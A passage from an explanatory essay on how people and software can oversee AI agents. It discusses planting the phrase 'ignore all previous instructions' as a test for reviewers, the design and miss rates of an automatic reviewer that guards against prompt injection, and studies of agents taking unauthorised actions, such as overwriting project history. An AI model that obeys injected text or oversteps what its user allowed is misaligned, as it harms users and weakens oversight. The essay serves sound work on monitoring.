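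But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped mainly with Ts. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make the students inspect more of the display. So planting "ignore all previous instructions" in web pages may do little to help reviewers notice a preselected charge.

Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted test. A company could run the same kind of test at work, because the dangerous text appears only in the request and nothing executes it. With web pages, the planted text should go only into the reviewer's copy, because the agent might obey it if it were in the agent's input.

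A modest number of tests would be enough to measure performance. A reviewer who handled 100 requests a day, with one in 50 planted, would see two tests a day, or 50 in about five weeks. If they caught 40% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Telling reviewers their results may also help, since people in the Python experiment fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done.

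It is unclear whether so few tests would make reviewers more alert. In the letter experiment, one trial in six was extra. If tests are too easy to recognise, reviewers could also learn to spot only the tests.

### Questions with definite answers

People in the Python experiment chose their own checks, and often chose ones that had no bearing on the defect. A company could instead assign questions that nobody can answer without reading the relevant text:

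- What will the customer pay today, and what will they pay each month?
- What does it cost to return the lamp?
- Which boxes had the shop already ticked?

A supervisor can compare the answers to these questions with the page, so they are also better evidence that someone read it than a click on "approve". Like warnings, though, the questions cover only problems somebody has thought of. None of the experiments described here compared assigned questions with a general instruction among people supervising agents.

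Becker and colleagues describe a related visual search experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back in another experiment, where people picked the closest match and then decided whether it was a target.

For web pages that an agent reads, the equivalent question would be "Which sentence looks most like an instruction to an AI?" The reviewer would have to name a sentence even on a clean page, so they couldn't dismiss the page with a quick "no". Another person or a program would then have to judge the sentence, and could still dismiss a real instruction.

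Several simpler procedures have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and splitting the display into two parts did not reduce it. Using an eye tracker to tell people which areas they hadn't looked at did not reduce it either, although similar cues had more encouraging results in the convoy experiment.

### Dividing the work

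Software is better suited than human reviewers to reading everything and applying fixed limits, because it doesn't get tired. It still makes mistakes, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains where they tend to occur.

The automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not page content or the agent's explanations. Its designers left these out so that neither text on a malicious page nor the agent's arguments could influence its approvals. A separate check scans everything the agent reads for prompt injections.

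In an early test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user is much better placed to say what they meant. Anthropic says the system is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

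Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division. When their software blocked every action it judged unsafe or unclear, the number of runs in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But when some of the records the software relied on were missing, blocking every unclear action reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%. They propose sending unclear cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

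For the lamp, software could enforce the £40 limit, compare the page with the agent's input and find the charges. The user would then get one request before payment: "You asked for a lamp under £40. This order costs £42 because the shop pre-selected a protection plan that costs £4 a month. Returning the lamp costs 20% of its price." The user would still have to decide, but wouldn't have to find the ninth paragraph first. A second reader or a list of assigned questions would be excessive for a lamp, but could be worthwhile for a large bank transfer.

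The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let human overseers understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay this requirement, which is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.
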